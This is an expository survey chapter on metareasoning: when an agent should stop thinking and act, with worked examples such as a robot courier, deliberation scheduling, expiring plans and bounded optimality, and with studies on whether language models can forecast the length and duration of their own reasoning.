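Svegliato and colleagues predict the rest of a run without data from past runs. Their method records the quality of the answer every tenth of a second, fits a curve to the results so far, and extends the curve. They compared it with Hansen and Zilberstein's method, which uses a profile built from past runs, on route problems of 50 to 90 cities, with 50 problems of each size. When both methods predicted the whole remaining run, the average loss of utility was 1.1 to 1.6% with the fitted curve and 1.8 to 3.65% with the profile. When they predicted only the next step,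 the losses were 14 to 37% with the curve and 34 to 57% with the profile. Progress on these problems often pauses and then resumes, so an agent that forecasts only the next tenth of a second can stop much too early.

Fitting a curve works because most anytime algorithms have diminishing returns. It would not help with a one-shot procedure, which gives no sign of progress until it finishes.

### Why no method can forecast every program

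There is also a limit in principle on predicting how long a computation will run. In work that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, mathematicians proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong about D in either case.

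Because the halting problem is unsolvable, no procedure can give a reliable upper limit on the running time of every program that halts. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any program up to its limit, since a program still running at that point would never halt. An agent can find out whether a program halts within an hour by running it for an hour, but by then the agent has used the time it wanted to forecast.

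The proof doesn't rule out good forecasts for particular kinds of program. The number of steps a standard sorting method takes depends in a known way on the length of the list, and a performance profile can be accurate for problems like those in its sample. An agent has much less information to base a forecast on when it writes a new program or faces an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Can language models predict the length of their reasoning?

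A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer and ends the chain with a special marker. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) treats the length of the chain as a waiting time, since at each step the model produces either the end marker or another token. If the chance of the end marker were always 1 in 1,000, the average chain would be 1,000 tokens long, and the number of tokens so far would not help predict how many remained. The paper hypothesizes that the question itself makes the length predictable.

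There is good evidence that a language model has some information about how long its reasoning will be before it starts. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the internal activity of open models just before they began to reason about mathematics problems. They fitted a linear formula to 90% of the problems and used it to predict the length of the reasoning on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.84 for one model and above 0.8 for a range of others. The formula may mostly detect how difficult a problem is, since the problems covered five levels of difficulty. But the signal also affects the length, since the reasoning became longer when the researchers shifted the models' activity in the direction associated with harder problems, and shorter when they shifted it the other way.

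The question doesn't fully determine how long the reasoning will be. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the first token has a large effect on the length. Changing that token altered the remaining length even when the text in between stayed the same. A forecast made before the first token can therefore give at best a range of likely lengths.

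Another approach is to train the model to keep to its forecast. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a model that first states a token budget, so that a user can decide whether to wait, and then writes a solution of about that length. Because the forecast is partly a commitment, its accuracy doesn't show that the model knew how much reasoning the problem needed.

### Can they predict the time in minutes?

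To convert tokens to seconds, an agent needs to know how fast its model is running. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer. The model's input doesn't normally indicate which hardware it is running on.

Garikaparthi asked four models how long they would take on 68 short tasks, then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, both small open models. The paper's claim that models overestimate by four to seven times therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it produced three to five times as many tokens, yet its median estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the actual time, so it evidently allowed little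 time for its own reasoning.

In another test, GPT-5 had to say which of two tasks would take it longer. It was right on only 2 of the 11 pairs in which the task that seemed harder was quicker. This suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty, but 11 pairs is a small sample, and in some pairs the two times differed by less than a second.

Newer models are better at estimating how long they will take, though still imprecise. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three of them 222 tasks in coding, research, computer use and question answering. Each model forecast how long each task would take it, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

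| Model | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

An error of 2 times means the forecast was double or half the actual time. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the running times, so the models could broadly tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual times on average. Dividing them by three would remove that bias but not the scatter. Some of the scatter is probably unavoidable, because a model may take different times on the same task, and each model did each task only once.

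An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also shows how an average can mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 had to rebuild programs from scratch and began by estimating how long it would take. Its estimates averaged 99 minutes, close to the 85-minute average of its runs, but most of the estimates were around an hour and a half, while the runs lasted anywhere from 10 to 177 minutes. GPT-5.5 made similar estimates but took 17.5 minutes on average.

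The models did much better at estimating how long they had already taken, as long as they had a record of the time. On 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the timestamps in its own session, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed those and all other time clues. Garikaparthi advises designers to keep a log of how long each type of task takes, which is a simple performance profile, and to look up the answer there instead of asking the model.

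Models can also revise their forecasts as they work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, information searches and software repairs. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time, and asked it either to give a range for the number of tokens it still needed or to declare the task impossible. On successful runs, the range contained the true number at most 46% of the time, and almost never for some models. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated.

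This is compatible with the finding that models overestimate their time in minutes. A model can underestimate how many tokens it will write and still overestimate the time if it also underestimates its writing speed. The two findings also came from different tasks and models.

The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model labeled a task impossible would still have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

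## When should an agent stop thinking and act?

An agent that can forecast how quickly its answer will improve can work out when more thought stops being worthwhile. The easiest case is a robot courier that has no fixed delivery times and only has to finish its round as early as possible, so an hour of planning delays it as much as an hour of driving.

### A minute of thought for a minute of driving

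Suppose that after d minutes of planning, the courier has a tour that takes 60 + 40e^(−d/10) minutes to drive. An unplanned tour takes 100 minutes, and no amount of planning will get it down to 60. Planning and driving together take

T(d) = d + 60 + 40e^(−d/10)

Another minute of planning adds a minute to this total but removes some driving. For problems like this one, Dean and Boddy's rule is to stop planning when another minute of thought would save less than a minute of action. After d minutes of planning, the courier's driving time falls at a rate of 4e^(−d/10) minutes per minute of planning. This rate starts at 4 and reaches 1 when d = 10 ln 4, or about 13.9 minutes.

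| Minutes of planning | Minutes of driving | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 84.3 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 74.7 | 84.7 |
| 13.9 | 70.0 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 65.4 | 85.4 |
| 30 | 62.0 | 92.0 |

The courier leaves with a tour that is ten minutes longer than the ideal one, because finding a better tour would take longer than driving the extra distance. It doesn't need a very accurate forecast, because stopping at any point between 10 and 18 minutes loses less than a minute. But if it plans for 40 minutes, it will finish later than if it hadn't planned at all.

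A minute of thinking and a minute of acting need not be equally bad. If driving uses fuel, so that a minute of it is as bad as two minutes of planning, the courier should keep planning until another minute of planning saves only half a minute of driving. That happens after 10 ln 8 minutes, or about 20.8 minutes.

The rule also assumes diminishing returns. A planner might find no improvement for five minutes and then produce a tour that is 30 minutes shorter. The first minute of planning saves no driving, so a courier that looked only at the next minute would leave immediately and finish 25 minutes later than it could have. With a planner like that, the courier has to compare the total planning and driving time for different stopping times.

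When the action has a deadline, the latest time to stop thinking depends on which action the agent will take, and that can change as it thinks. The robot at the conveyor belt may think for four of its five seconds because it expects to press a button. If it then decides to grasp the object instead, which takes two seconds, it is a second too late. Dean and Boddy's scheduler therefore has to recalculate whenever the time needed for the best reaction changes significantly.

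Sometimes an agent should also wait before it starts thinking. Dean and Boddy describe a robot that gets only one set of sensor readings before an event. If it takes them early, it has more time to think but has to extrapolate further. Suppose that when it takes the readings x seconds before the event, deliberation adds 10x points and extrapolation errors remove x² points. The net gain, 10x − x², is largest at five seconds. A robot that knows about the event 20 seconds ahead should therefore spend 15 seconds on something else before taking its readings.

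### Dividing thinking time among several events

An agent preparing for several events has to decide which one to think about, as well as when to stop, a problem called deliberation scheduling. Suppose it has to respond to event 1 at minute 10 and event 2 at minute 20. Thinking about event 1 earns 4 points a minute for the first five minutes and 2 points a minute after that. Thinking about event 2 earns 6 points a minute for the first ten minutes and 3 points a minute after that.

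Schut and Wooldridge describe an algorithm by Boddy and Dean that works backwards from the last deadline. Between minutes 10 and 20, only event 2 is still to come, so the algorithm gives it all ten minutes, at 6 points each. Before minute 10, both events are still to come. A minute spent on event 1 adds 4 points, while another minute on event 2 adds only 3, because its ten best minutes are already scheduled. The algorithm therefore gives five minutes to event 1. After that, another minute on event 1 would add only 2 points, so the remaining five minutes go to event 2.

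The agent then sorts this time into continuous blocks. It thinks about event 1 until minute 5 and about event 2 until minute 20. Two more obvious methods do worse:

| Method | Minutes on event 1 | Minutes on event 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work backwards from the last deadline | 5 | 15 | 20 + 75 = 95 |
| Nearest deadline first | 10 | 10 | 30 + 60 = 90 |
| Steepest gain first | 0 | 20 | 0 + 90 = 90 |

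If the agent serves the nearest deadline first, it spends five minutes on event 1 at 2 points each when it could have earned 3 points each on event 2. If it follows the steepest gain, it thinks about event 2 from the start, at 6 points a minute, and has missed event 1 by minute 10, although it could have earned those same points on event 2 afterwards. Working backwards avoids this mistake because the agent fills the late minutes, which have the fewest possible uses, before allocating the early ones.

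Boddy and Dean proved in 1994 that their algorithm finds the best schedule, assuming diminishing returns, known event times, and responses whose values add up. If a new event appears, the agent must calculate a new schedule. If the agent has only probabilities for when an event will occur, thinking about it late may be a waste because the event may already have happened. Schut and Wooldridge describe an extension of the algorithm that accounts for this.

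Dividing time among problems is much harder without diminishing returns. Suppose three problems share a deadline in ten minutes. Problem A earns 10 points if the agent gives it six minutes, B and C each earn 8 points for five minutes, and less time earns nothing. A earns the most points per minute, but it leaves only four minutes, too few for B or C. Doing B and C instead earns 16 points. Deciding how to fill the time is like packing a bag with items of different sizes and values, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case.

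### When options expire during planning

A traveller who has to reach the airport needs only one plan that works, whereas an agent with several events can gain something from each one. Some plans also become useless while the traveller is still making them. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that can take a taxi or a bus. The agent should work out the details of the bus journey only if it can finish before the bus leaves. If each plan needs five more minutes of work and both expire in six, the agent should give all its time to one of them, because dividing the time equally would leave both unfinished.

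Their model has several planning processes that share one processor. For each process i, the agent knows the probability Mᵢ(t) that it will finish within t minutes of computing. The agent's aim is to maximise the chance that at least one process finishes before its deadline. If the deadlines are known, and process i receives tᵢ minutes before its own deadline, the probability that all of them fail is

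Π [1 − Mᵢ(tᵢ)]

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term for each process, so the agent can minimise the sum instead. The problem then has the same form as deliberation scheduling. The agent can solve it exactly by working backwards from the last deadline, as long as each extra minute reduces a process's term by no more than the previous minute did.

Real planners seldom meet this condition. A planning process usually has almost no chance of finishing until it has run for some minimum time, and then the chance rises quickly. The deadline may also be uncertain, because the agent may not learn which bus it has to catch until it adds the last step of the plan. Shperberg and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known.

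They therefore propose a greedy rule. For each process, the agent finds the running time that gives the largest average reduction in the logarithm per minute. It gives the next unit of time to the process with the best average, and then calculates again. The researchers tested this rule on processes with several kinds of running-time distribution, including some taken from a planner working on a robot logistics competition. They ran each method 500 times in each setting, with between 2 and 100 processes. The average success rates were:

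| Method | Known deadlines | Uncertain deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 82% | 73% |
| Working backwards | 78% | 41% |
| Most promising plan first | 58% | 45% |
| Random choice | 35% | 41% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 39% |

Working backwards did best when the deadlines were known and returns diminished, as the theory predicts. It did poorly with uncertain deadlines, probably because it treated each deadline as fixed at its median time. Equal shares failed completely in one setting with 100 processes, where the greedy rule succeeded every time. With only two processes, the researchers could sometimes calculate the best policy, and the greedy rule's success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below that policy's.

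The greedy rule could also give a bonus to processes with early deadlines, but it did best with the bonus set to zero. A later version instead measured urgency by how much a delay would reduce a process's chance of success. In 2021, the researchers built this version into a planner called OPTIC, and it gave the best results yet on problems where outside deadlines matter.

### Planning before or during the journey

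In the cases so far, the agent finishes thinking before it acts. An agent with separate hardware for planning and movement can do both at once. *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1995) studied both arrangements with a simulated robot on one floor of a university building. The robot could overshoot, turn too far or slip sideways, so a complete plan had to include an action for every position and heading it might end up in.

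Calculating all those actions takes too long on a large map. The planner therefore starts with an "envelope", a small set of positions around one path to the goal, and finds the best action for each. The robot follows simple reflexes outside the envelope. If there is more time, the planner adds the positions the robot is most likely to stray into and recalculates.

The extra time is useful, for example, when a robot has to pass a stairwell. With a small envelope that leaves out the stairwell, the robot plans the shortest path past it, and might fall down the stairs if it set out with that plan. Once the envelope includes the stairwell, the path bends around it, and with a still larger envelope the robot takes a longer and safer route.

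When the robot plans before moving, it keeps enlarging the envelope until a deadline and then follows the resulting plan. This method produced a good plan sooner than planning for the whole floor at once.

When the planner works during the journey, it regularly receives the robot's current position and sends back a new plan. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so the planner has to predict where it will be when the plan arrives. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may be outside the new envelope and have to rely on its reflexes until the next plan. On small maps, this method reached the goal no faster than recalculating the plan for the whole map while moving, but on larger maps it was much faster.

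Dean and colleagues also tested robots that followed a single path and replanned only when they left it. These did better than the researchers expected, because a robot on this map can usually undo a wrong move. They fell behind as movements became less reliable and mistakes more serious.

### Starting before the plan is complete

An agent gains the most from acting early when it already knows how its plan will begin. Suppose every reasonable tour for the robot courier starts with the same ten-minute drive. The courier can leave immediately and plan on the way. It should still plan for 13.9 minutes, but the first ten minutes of planning no longer delay it, so it finishes after 73.9 minutes instead of 83.9.

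If the courier drove in the wrong direction, it needs another ten minutes to come back. By then it has been planning for 20 minutes and has a tour that takes 65.4 minutes to drive. It finishes after 85.4 minutes, only about 1.5 minutes later than if it had waited and planned first. Leaving early is therefore better unless the chance of a wrong start is above 87%. The mistake adds so little time because the courier can reverse it and keeps the results of its thinking. If it had boarded a ferry with no return crossing that day, it would have lost the whole day.

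Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, add such early actions to the model of expiring plans. Their example is an agent that has to be at terminal C of an airport in 30 minutes:

- A train leaves in six minutes and takes 22. There is a 20% chance that the agent will also need a ten-minute bus ride between terminals. Completing the plan takes eight minutes of computing.
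- A taxi takes two minutes to call and 20 to drive to the terminal. Paying takes either one minute or ten, with equal probability. Completing the plan takes either four minutes or eight, also with equal probability.

If the agent has to finish planning before it acts, the train will leave before the train plan is ready. The taxi plan works only if planning takes four minutes and paying takes one, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

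An agent that may act earlier has a better policy. It works on the taxi plan for four minutes. If it then has a complete plan that will get it there in time, it calls a taxi. Otherwise it boards the train and keeps planning. Its chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Most of this gain comes from letting the agent board without a complete plan. An agent that simply took the train would succeed 80% of the time, so the four minutes of thought about the taxi add only 5 percentage points. If the agent had only 25 minutes, completing a plan first would guarantee failure, but calling the taxi immediately would give it a 50% chance of success.

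Early commitment also rules out other plans. Once the agent is on the train, it cannot get back in time to take a taxi, so it will be late if it finds that it needs the bus. Elboher and colleagues prove that when the deadlines are known, there is always a best policy that delays every physical action as long as possible. Waiting keeps the other plans available, and arriving early earns nothing in their model. The robot courier, which has to finish as early as possible, would lose time by waiting.

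The researchers tested several methods on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small board. They first solved 10,000 puzzles to learn the typical lengths of searches and solutions. They gave each method a set of partial solutions, a deadline, and moves that took one, two or three units of time. Most methods usually succeeded when moves took one unit. As moves became slower, methods that completed a plan before acting did worse, while those that could move during the search had more time to compute and did better.

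The model leaves out some of the risk of acting early because it assumes that every action has its expected effect. The agent is uncertain only about how long its planning and the rest of its plan will take. The researchers also tested each decision by itself, outside a working planner.

### Checking a plan after setting out

An agent that has started to carry out a plan still has to decide when to think again. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a grid of tiles and holes to study such decisions. They expected the best way to control an agent's reasoning to depend largely on its environment.

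Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this by varying how often agents reconsidered their plans and how quickly the grid changed. A "bold" agent finished its whole plan before thinking again, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents scored higher when the grid changed slowly, because most checks would only have confirmed the plan. When it changed quickly, cautious agents scored higher because they gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby.

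How soon an agent should check its target depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose an agent is five moves from its target hole, and checking that the hole is still there takes as long as one move. If the hole has disappeared, the check saves five moves, so it is worthwhile when the probability of that is above 1/5. The probability might take a hundred moves to pass 1/5 in a slow world, but only two or three in a fast one.

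Performance also depended on how much the agent could observe and how reliably its actions worked. In these experiments, the designer fixed how often each agent reconsidered. If the world changed quickly at some times and slowly at others, an agent would need to adjust that rate itself.

### Deciding at every step

An agent can adjust how long it thinks by estimating, before each move, whether more planning is worthwhile. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) tests this in simulated worlds of 100 × 100 cells, where winds push the agent as it travels towards a goal. At each step, the agent either moves or thinks, and both incur a penalty.

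Lin's agent uses a planner that keeps an upper limit on the cost of reaching the goal by each move. Planning lowers these limits, usually by less each round. The agent assumes that another round will lower each limit by no more than the last one did, and uses this to estimate the chance that a different move will become the best one. The estimate is myopic because it covers only one more round, but the agent repeats it at every step.

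The four worlds differed in what happened while the agent was thinking. The best routes below are those of an agent that already knows the best policy and doesn't need to think:

| World | What happens during thinking | Cost of the unplanned route | Cost of the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | The agent stays where it is | 767 to 1,089 | 68 to 104 |
| Traps | The agent stays where it is, but thinking or moving in the starting cell costs 100 instead of about 10 | 979 | 114 |
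| DynamicNOP-1 | The wind carries the agent, usually away from the goal | 251 | 66 |
| DynamicNOP-2 | As in DynamicNOP-1, but the top row has a wind towards the goal | 119 | 66 |

Lin compared this agent with simpler ones, including some that thought for a fixed number of rounds at the start and others that thought with a fixed probability at each step. Each agent made 1,000 journeys in every condition. In the Stochastic world, Lin's agent did better than the best of the simpler agents at every combination of costs. In Traps, it thought for one round in the starting cell, then moved away before thinking again. When thinking costs much less somewhere else, an agent can gain by acting before it knows the best route.

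Lin's agent had the most trouble in DynamicNOP-1, where thinking for one to three rounds at the start and then moving was nearly optimal. The agent often did well, but sometimes it thought for too long and the wind carried it into a cell it had never visited. It had no record for that cell of how quickly planning lowered its limits, so it had to think again, and the wind carried it further away. It did much better in DynamicNOP-2, because the wind in the top row gave it another way to reach the goal after a mistake.

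Lin found that looking several rounds ahead made performance worse, because the errors in each predicted round added to those in the next.

### Learning when to think

An agent can also learn when to think without estimating the value of each computation. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained five neural networks to navigate small mazes and compared them with 94 people doing the same task. Each maze had 16 squares and a hidden reward. After finding the reward, the player was moved to a random square and had to return to the reward, as many times as possible in 20 seconds.

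At each step, the network could either move or perform a "rollout", in which it imagined up to eight moves and received the result as an extra input. The researchers assumed that a move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120. By Dean and Boddy's rule, a rollout is worthwhile if it shortens the route by more than 120/400 = 0.3 moves on average. A rollout gives the network no new information about the maze, so any benefit comes from computation alone.

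After training on eight million episodes, the networks used rollouts on about 30% of their steps. At that rate, a 20-second episode contains about 44 moves and 19 rollouts, compared with 50 moves if the network never uses rollouts. Despite having fewer moves, the networks took nearly the shortest path to the reward.

The researchers estimated how long people thought before each move by taking their response time and subtracting the time needed to see the maze and respond. They measured the subtracted time in separate episodes that showed the best path. People thought longest when they were far from the reward and before the first move from a new square. The networks used more rollouts in the same situations, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

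The match supports the idea that people sensibly trade time for better moves. It doesn't show that people use rollouts, since any good planner would need more time for longer routes. The amount of thinking also depends on the durations the researchers chose for rollouts and moves. If a rollout took as long as a move, it would have to save a whole move on average to be worthwhile, and the networks would probably use fewer of them.

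The maze networks learned when to think but had only one way of thinking. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained a network that also chooses what to think about. In one task, it had to pick the best of two or three snacks, and it could first examine any of them to get a noisy estimate of its value. Each look carried a small penalty, and switching to a different snack added another.

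The network learned to examine snacks whose values were uncertain or close to that of the leading option. With three snacks, it became less likely to look at the worst one as time went on, and people's eye movements followed the same pattern. In a planning task, it learned to explore the most promising path first. This work uses penalties in place of real time pressure. The snacks stay the same however long the network thinks, so it never has to learn that an option might disappear.

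## Does deciding what to think about cost more than it saves?

Choosing which computation to run is also a computation, and it takes time that the agent could have spent running one of the options. The agent could also think about how to make that choice, then about how to think about it, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for the whole theory, because if an agent chooses its actions imperfectly for lack of time, there is no obvious reason to expect it to choose its computations any better.

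Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each second of delay. Before acting, it can run one of two simulations, each taking 5 seconds. One would improve its action by 16 points and the other by 8, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks at random, it gains 12 − 5 = 7 points on average. A metalevel step could identify the better simulation first. If this step takes 1 second, the agent gains 16 − 5 − 1 = 10 points. If it takes 6 seconds, the agent gains only 5 points and would have done better to pick at random.

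Now suppose the agent thinks the metalevel step is equally likely to take 1 second or 6 seconds. Always taking the step gains 7.5 points on average. If the agent knew in advance how long the step would take, it could skip the slow ones and gain 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 points on average. It should therefore spend at most 4 seconds identifying the better simulation, but at most 1 second finding out how long that would take.

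The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 2001 that an agent cannot optimise its way through an unfamiliar problem in a limited time. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) restates the argument. The agent has no ready-made rule for the problem, so it must decide how to divide its time, then how to divide the time for deciding that, and so on, and the total is infinite. The time per level cannot shrink fast enough to make the total finite, because on a real computer every level takes at least one instruction. The agent must therefore start somewhere without having worked out that this is the best place to start. The practical question is how much it loses by doing so.

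Sezener observes that an agent with a good method of reasoning will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same answer after more computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either, which Sezener compares to training a neural network. Random changes to the network take almost no computation but achieve little, while Newton's method calculates each change carefully and is slow. Rough estimates of the best change, which take little computation, often work better than both. Recent results with language models also suggest that some metareasoning is worthwhile. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents with an explicit step for choosing their next piece of work beat agents without one in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, although they also used more of their budgets.

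### How hard the choice can be

Lin analysed an agent that can either act or run one more instruction of its planning program. The best choice depends on the states of both the world and the program. Lin proved that finding the best policy takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner. However, the method in the proof runs the planner to the end, records every state it passes through, and then solves a larger problem built from those states. By then the agent has its finished plan, so it no longer needs to know when to stop planning. There may be a quicker way, but Lin could not rule out having to solve the original problem first.

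In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm studied three choices that most metareasoning systems have to make in some form.

**Dividing time among problems.** A newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows how much it would save by spending any given time on each. With five hours, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. Finding the best division is NP-complete, although Boddy and Dean's algorithm is fast when returns diminish. The problem has only been shown to be hard in the weak sense, which doesn't rule out methods that are fast when the numbers are small. For example, if the company counts time in whole minutes, it can tabulate the best savings from one city, then from two, then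 from all three.

**Choosing which action to evaluate.** A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all:

| Option | Chance of success | Utility if successful | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| No digging | Certain | 1 | None |

Finding nothing is worth 0. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even deciding whether a particular test is a best first step is NP-hard. This remains true when each action has at most one test and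 can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

**Choosing how to identify a situation.** A robot reaches a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 points for descending a staircase and 1 for jumping over a hole, but the wrong action will destroy it, so it must walk away unless it is certain. It can ask whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object hits the ground, and whether there is a way around the gap. If it has time for only one question, it should ask whether it is indoors, because a yes would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first. The result can never identify the gap by itself, but it determines which question to ask next. This plan is worth 5/12 of a point, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other questions.

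This problem is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each question. When the answers can vary by chance, it is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include everything in NP and probably harder problems.

These results concern the best possible choice in the worst case, but for most agents, a good choice in a typical case would be enough. In the digging example, starting with the wrong test loses at most 0.05 points, while doing no tests loses 0.78. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. They recommend looking for approximate methods and special cases that can be solved quickly.

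### Giving metareasoning a share of the time

One way to control the cost of metareasoning is to include it in the calculation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the agent's total time into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

Here t_e is the time for solving the problem, t_m is the time for metareasoning about how to solve it, and t_mm is the time for working out how long the other two should be. Horvitz and Breese solve their equations in advance, so the agent only has to put numbers into a formula, which makes t_mm a small constant.

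In Horvitz and Breese's simplest case, the agent only decides when to stop. Its answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds of work, and each second of delay reduces utility by c. The best time to stop is ln(k/c)/k. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net utility of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and the net utility falls to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese assume that applying the formula takes a hundredth of a second, which lowers the net utility by less than 0.001 in either case. But if applying it took more than about 0.27 seconds when c is 0.08, the agent would do better to act immediately.

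They then let metareasoning speed up the work itself, for example by putting a problem into a form that is easier to solve. Suppose the agent needs an answer worth 95% of a perfect one. With a rate of improvement k, this takes about 3/k seconds. Without preparation k is 0.1, and each second of preparation adds 0.03 to it:

| Seconds of preparation | Seconds of solving | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
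| 3 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| 6.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 33.0 |

The agent should spend 40% of its time on preparation, but 30 seconds of preparation is worse than none. If k were already 0.4, the agent could solve the problem in 7.5 seconds. The first second of preparation would then save only about half a second of solving time, so the agent should start solving immediately.

The formula prevents the regress because Horvitz and Breese did the difficult reasoning in advance. The agent still needs to know how fast it can solve the problem and how much preparation will help. If it has solved many similar problems, it can look up these numbers. If the problem is unfamiliar, estimating them could take longer than solving it.

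### Closing the regress on paper

Economists face the regress when they want to predict what a person with limited reasoning ability will do. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) argues that it can be consistent to assume that someone who can't find the best action will find the best procedure for choosing one, even though this seems inconsistent.

Suppose someone can take either $100 or a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. They have the number but haven't tested it, so they treat the payment as uncertain. They can choose immediately or try to test the number first. They may also be unsure whether their calculator can do the test, and could buy a book of algorithms to find out. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which may bring further options for resolving it.

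Lipman starts with the set of physical actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those, and so on. He aims to reach a set that already contains every way of resolving the person's uncertainty about its members, so that repeating the process adds nothing. The only remaining assumption is that the person chooses whatever seems best to them.

Lipman proves that such a set always exists if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can address. The process may have to continue beyond an infinite number of rounds. For example, a procedure that does a computation from the first round, then one from the second, and so on forever doesn't belong to any of those rounds, so it becomes available only after all of them. An ordinary infinite sequence of rounds is enough if each procedure has a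 bounded number of steps, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each computation addresses finitely many aspects of the uncertainty. A digital computer with a deadline meets the first two conditions, and plausibly the third.

The economist goes through this process, not the person, so it takes none of the person's time. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the set, and it takes the person's beliefs about each option as given, even if they are mistaken. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some uncertainty always remains. The result lets us consistently describe a limited agent as choosing its computations optimally given its own beliefs, but it doesn't help an engineer build an agent that chooses well.

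### Choosing a program instead of a computation

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what has to be optimal. They compare four notions of rationality:

| Notion | What has to be the best | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action, given the evidence so far | No real program can calculate it in time |
| Calculative rationality | The action finally returned, judged as of when deliberation began | The answer may come far too late |
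| Metalevel rationality | The computations and action for each decision | Finding them takes time that the definition ignores |
| Bounded optimality | The whole program, for a given machine and environment | Someone has to find the program |

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the same environments. In symbols, the best program is

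l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

where M is the machine, E is a set of possible environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. Any time that a program spends thinking, or thinking about thinking, delays its actions and so is already included in V. The agent doesn't have to justify each step of its reasoning separately. If a crude rule for choosing computations leads to better results than a careful one, the better program uses the crude rule.

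Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always achievable. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of these programs must have the best expected score under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

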